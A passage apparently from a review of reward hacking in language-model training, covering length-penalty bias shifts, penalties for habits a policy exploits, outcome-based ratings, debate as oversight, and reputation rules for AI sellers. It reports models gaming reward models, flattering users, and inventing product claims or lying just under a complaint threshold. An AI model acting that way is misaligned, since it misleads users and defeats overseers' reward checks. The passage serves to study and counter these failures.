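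The penalty must have caused these changes, because training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Dropping hedges raises the reward in two ways, since it shortens the answer and reward models give hedged answers lower scores. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it is much larger than the rise in confidence and the model may simply have had less room to reason in shorter answers.

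Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and agreement. They analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

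Standard tests can miss such failures. One published method removes the correlation between a reward model's scores and the length of answers. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of this correlation across a whole test fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. The effect on the quality of the selected answers was mixed.

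They prove more generally that no test that scores a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the trained model produces, and the fixed collection may contain few like them. A developer therefore has to optimise against the corrected reward and measure both accuracy and several kinds of appeal in the results. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

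### Adding penalties during training

If new biases keep appearing, a developer can look for them during training. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores every five steps, looking for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It adds a description of any new habit to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list and deducts 0.5 points for each match. A habit leaves the list once the policy stops showing it.

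Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling and story writing with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They evaluated the results on benchmarks that were not part of the reward.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
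| Stories, with added penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, reward scores kept rising while benchmark results got worse. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties delayed and reduced the decline in benchmark results but did not eliminate it.

The researchers also tried to repair the counselling reward model by retraining it. To the original set of about 30,000 pairs of replies, they added about 15,000 in which the reply with the bad habits lost. The policy then exploited the new reward model through mostly different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), so that test did not reveal that they could be exploited, the problem Lamparth and colleagues describe.

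This method is better at detecting superficial appeal than inaccuracy. A model reading 32 answers can detect that most of them begin with "Okay", but invented facts are harder to detect because they differ from one answer to the next. The benchmarks did not measure factual accuracy directly. The penalties for dishonest tactics in the Old Bailey games came closer to measuring it, because the judge had a list of the evidence.

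### Raters who know more

Better ratings would remove some biases before a reward model could learn them. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training became much safer when the customer learned how a purchase had turned out before rating the conversation. The method needs no real purchases, because a language model simulates the purchase and its result for the rater to see.

The simulator does not use the assistant's claims as evidence about the product, so exaggeration cannot improve the result the rater sees. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said. An inaccurate simulator could still reward poor advice for other reasons.

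They then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, who chose products with an assistant's help. Participants rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The value of a purchase ranges from −1 to 1, as in the simulated shop.

| Training ratings given | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Average value | Regretted the purchase |
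|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared the assistants by immediate ratings would have found them about equal, and might have released the worse one. The benefit extended beyond shopping. On tests of whether models invent facts, the starting model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the other version averaged 0.50.

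The shop is an unusually easy case because a table of features is enough to determine whether a product is suitable. Someone who asks whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a simulator would have to guess the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

Expert raters can judge some answers without waiting for an outcome. The researchers who voted on SciArena, for example, did not reward irrelevant citations, unlike ordinary users. But a reward model can be unsafe to optimise even when experts supply the ratings, as clinical psychologists did in the counselling experiment. Baldo and colleagues also cite a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI replies with a shared marking scheme.

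Tools can do some of the checking that raters skip. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used software that compares every quotation with the source text and marks whether it is genuine. Their judges could not read the source, but they could see which quotations were genuine. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the next sentence, so the researchers also gave each speaker an opponent.

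### Debate

In Khan and colleagues' debates, two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Both copies could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not. After three rounds and at most 900 words, the judge chose an answer. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

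| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo got 92.5% right when it could read the story, so debate closed most of the gap.

Khan and colleagues made the speakers more persuasive through best-of-N sampling, choosing the drafts that a model without access to the story rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this helped the wrong side more than the right one, and judges became less accurate. In debates, it helped the right side more, and judges became more accurate. The selection did not use the correct answers in either case.

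The difference probably arises because an opponent can quote the passage that an adviser has an incentive to leave out. Economic theory also predicts that competition will favour the truth when rivals have opposed interests and the evidence can be verified.

These debates also favoured the truth in other ways. The judges lacked only the text of the story, whereas a judge of advanced mathematics might not understand the arguments. The story contained evidence for the right answer, and the debaters were 2023 models that the researchers had improved by selection, not training.

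Later experiments with human judges produced broadly similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made people more accurate, and the gains were larger when they had been less confident. A single adviser did not help; accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. For weaker AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. These mixed results are a practical problem because people cannot judge a debate for every answer in a large training run.

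*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges. People with either mainstream or sceptical views, and language models instructed to imitate such people, judged claims about COVID-19. After a debate, the people judged 70.1% of claims correctly and the models 78.5%. The models may have already known more about COVID-19, whereas the 2026 experiment controlled for judges' prior knowledge.

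The closest test of debate as a reward is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. The paper also describes 2025 research on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden faults in code. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

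In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. They suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the reverse in debates. The results are compatible because Jones's students, like the judges who questioned a single adviser, heard only one side.

### Reputation without proof

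Sellers in an online market rarely debate one another, and the platform often cannot check what they claim. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for AI sellers that relies only on complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers a little every round and falls by

c · (1 + 3.6r) · max(0, D − 0.075).

Here D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. A complaint rate below 7.5% carries no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The term in r makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as heavy for sellers with a high reputation, on the assumption that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less.

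In simulated markets where four older models ran the sellers, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They lost 9% of sales under a flat penalty and 11% under the same rule without the 7.5% allowance. Dishonest sellers lost customers because their reputations fell, so they misled fewer buyers.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when each fall in reputation also added a note to their instructions, which told them to watch their sales and reconsider their latest changes but did not mention honesty. When the sellers kept the note in memory, the share of added attributes that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for the two commercial models. A generic note added at the same moments had no effect.

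A platform can impose the penalty but cannot normally write a seller's instructions. The seller would have to add the note, and might do so because false claims eventually lose sales under this rule.

A calculating seller could also lie just enough to stay within the allowance. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If 55% of misled buyers complain, the seller can invent 5% of its added claims without a penalty. If only 10% complain, it can invent half of them, and if 7.5% do, it can invent all of them. When Yang and colleagues told the models to exploit the allowance, the models invented far too many claims and lost their reputations.

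The rule therefore depends on misled buyers finding out and complaining. In the simulation, the complaint rate rose automatically with the amount of made-up content, but a real customer who buys a cream because its listing says "clinically tested" may never learn that nobody tested it.
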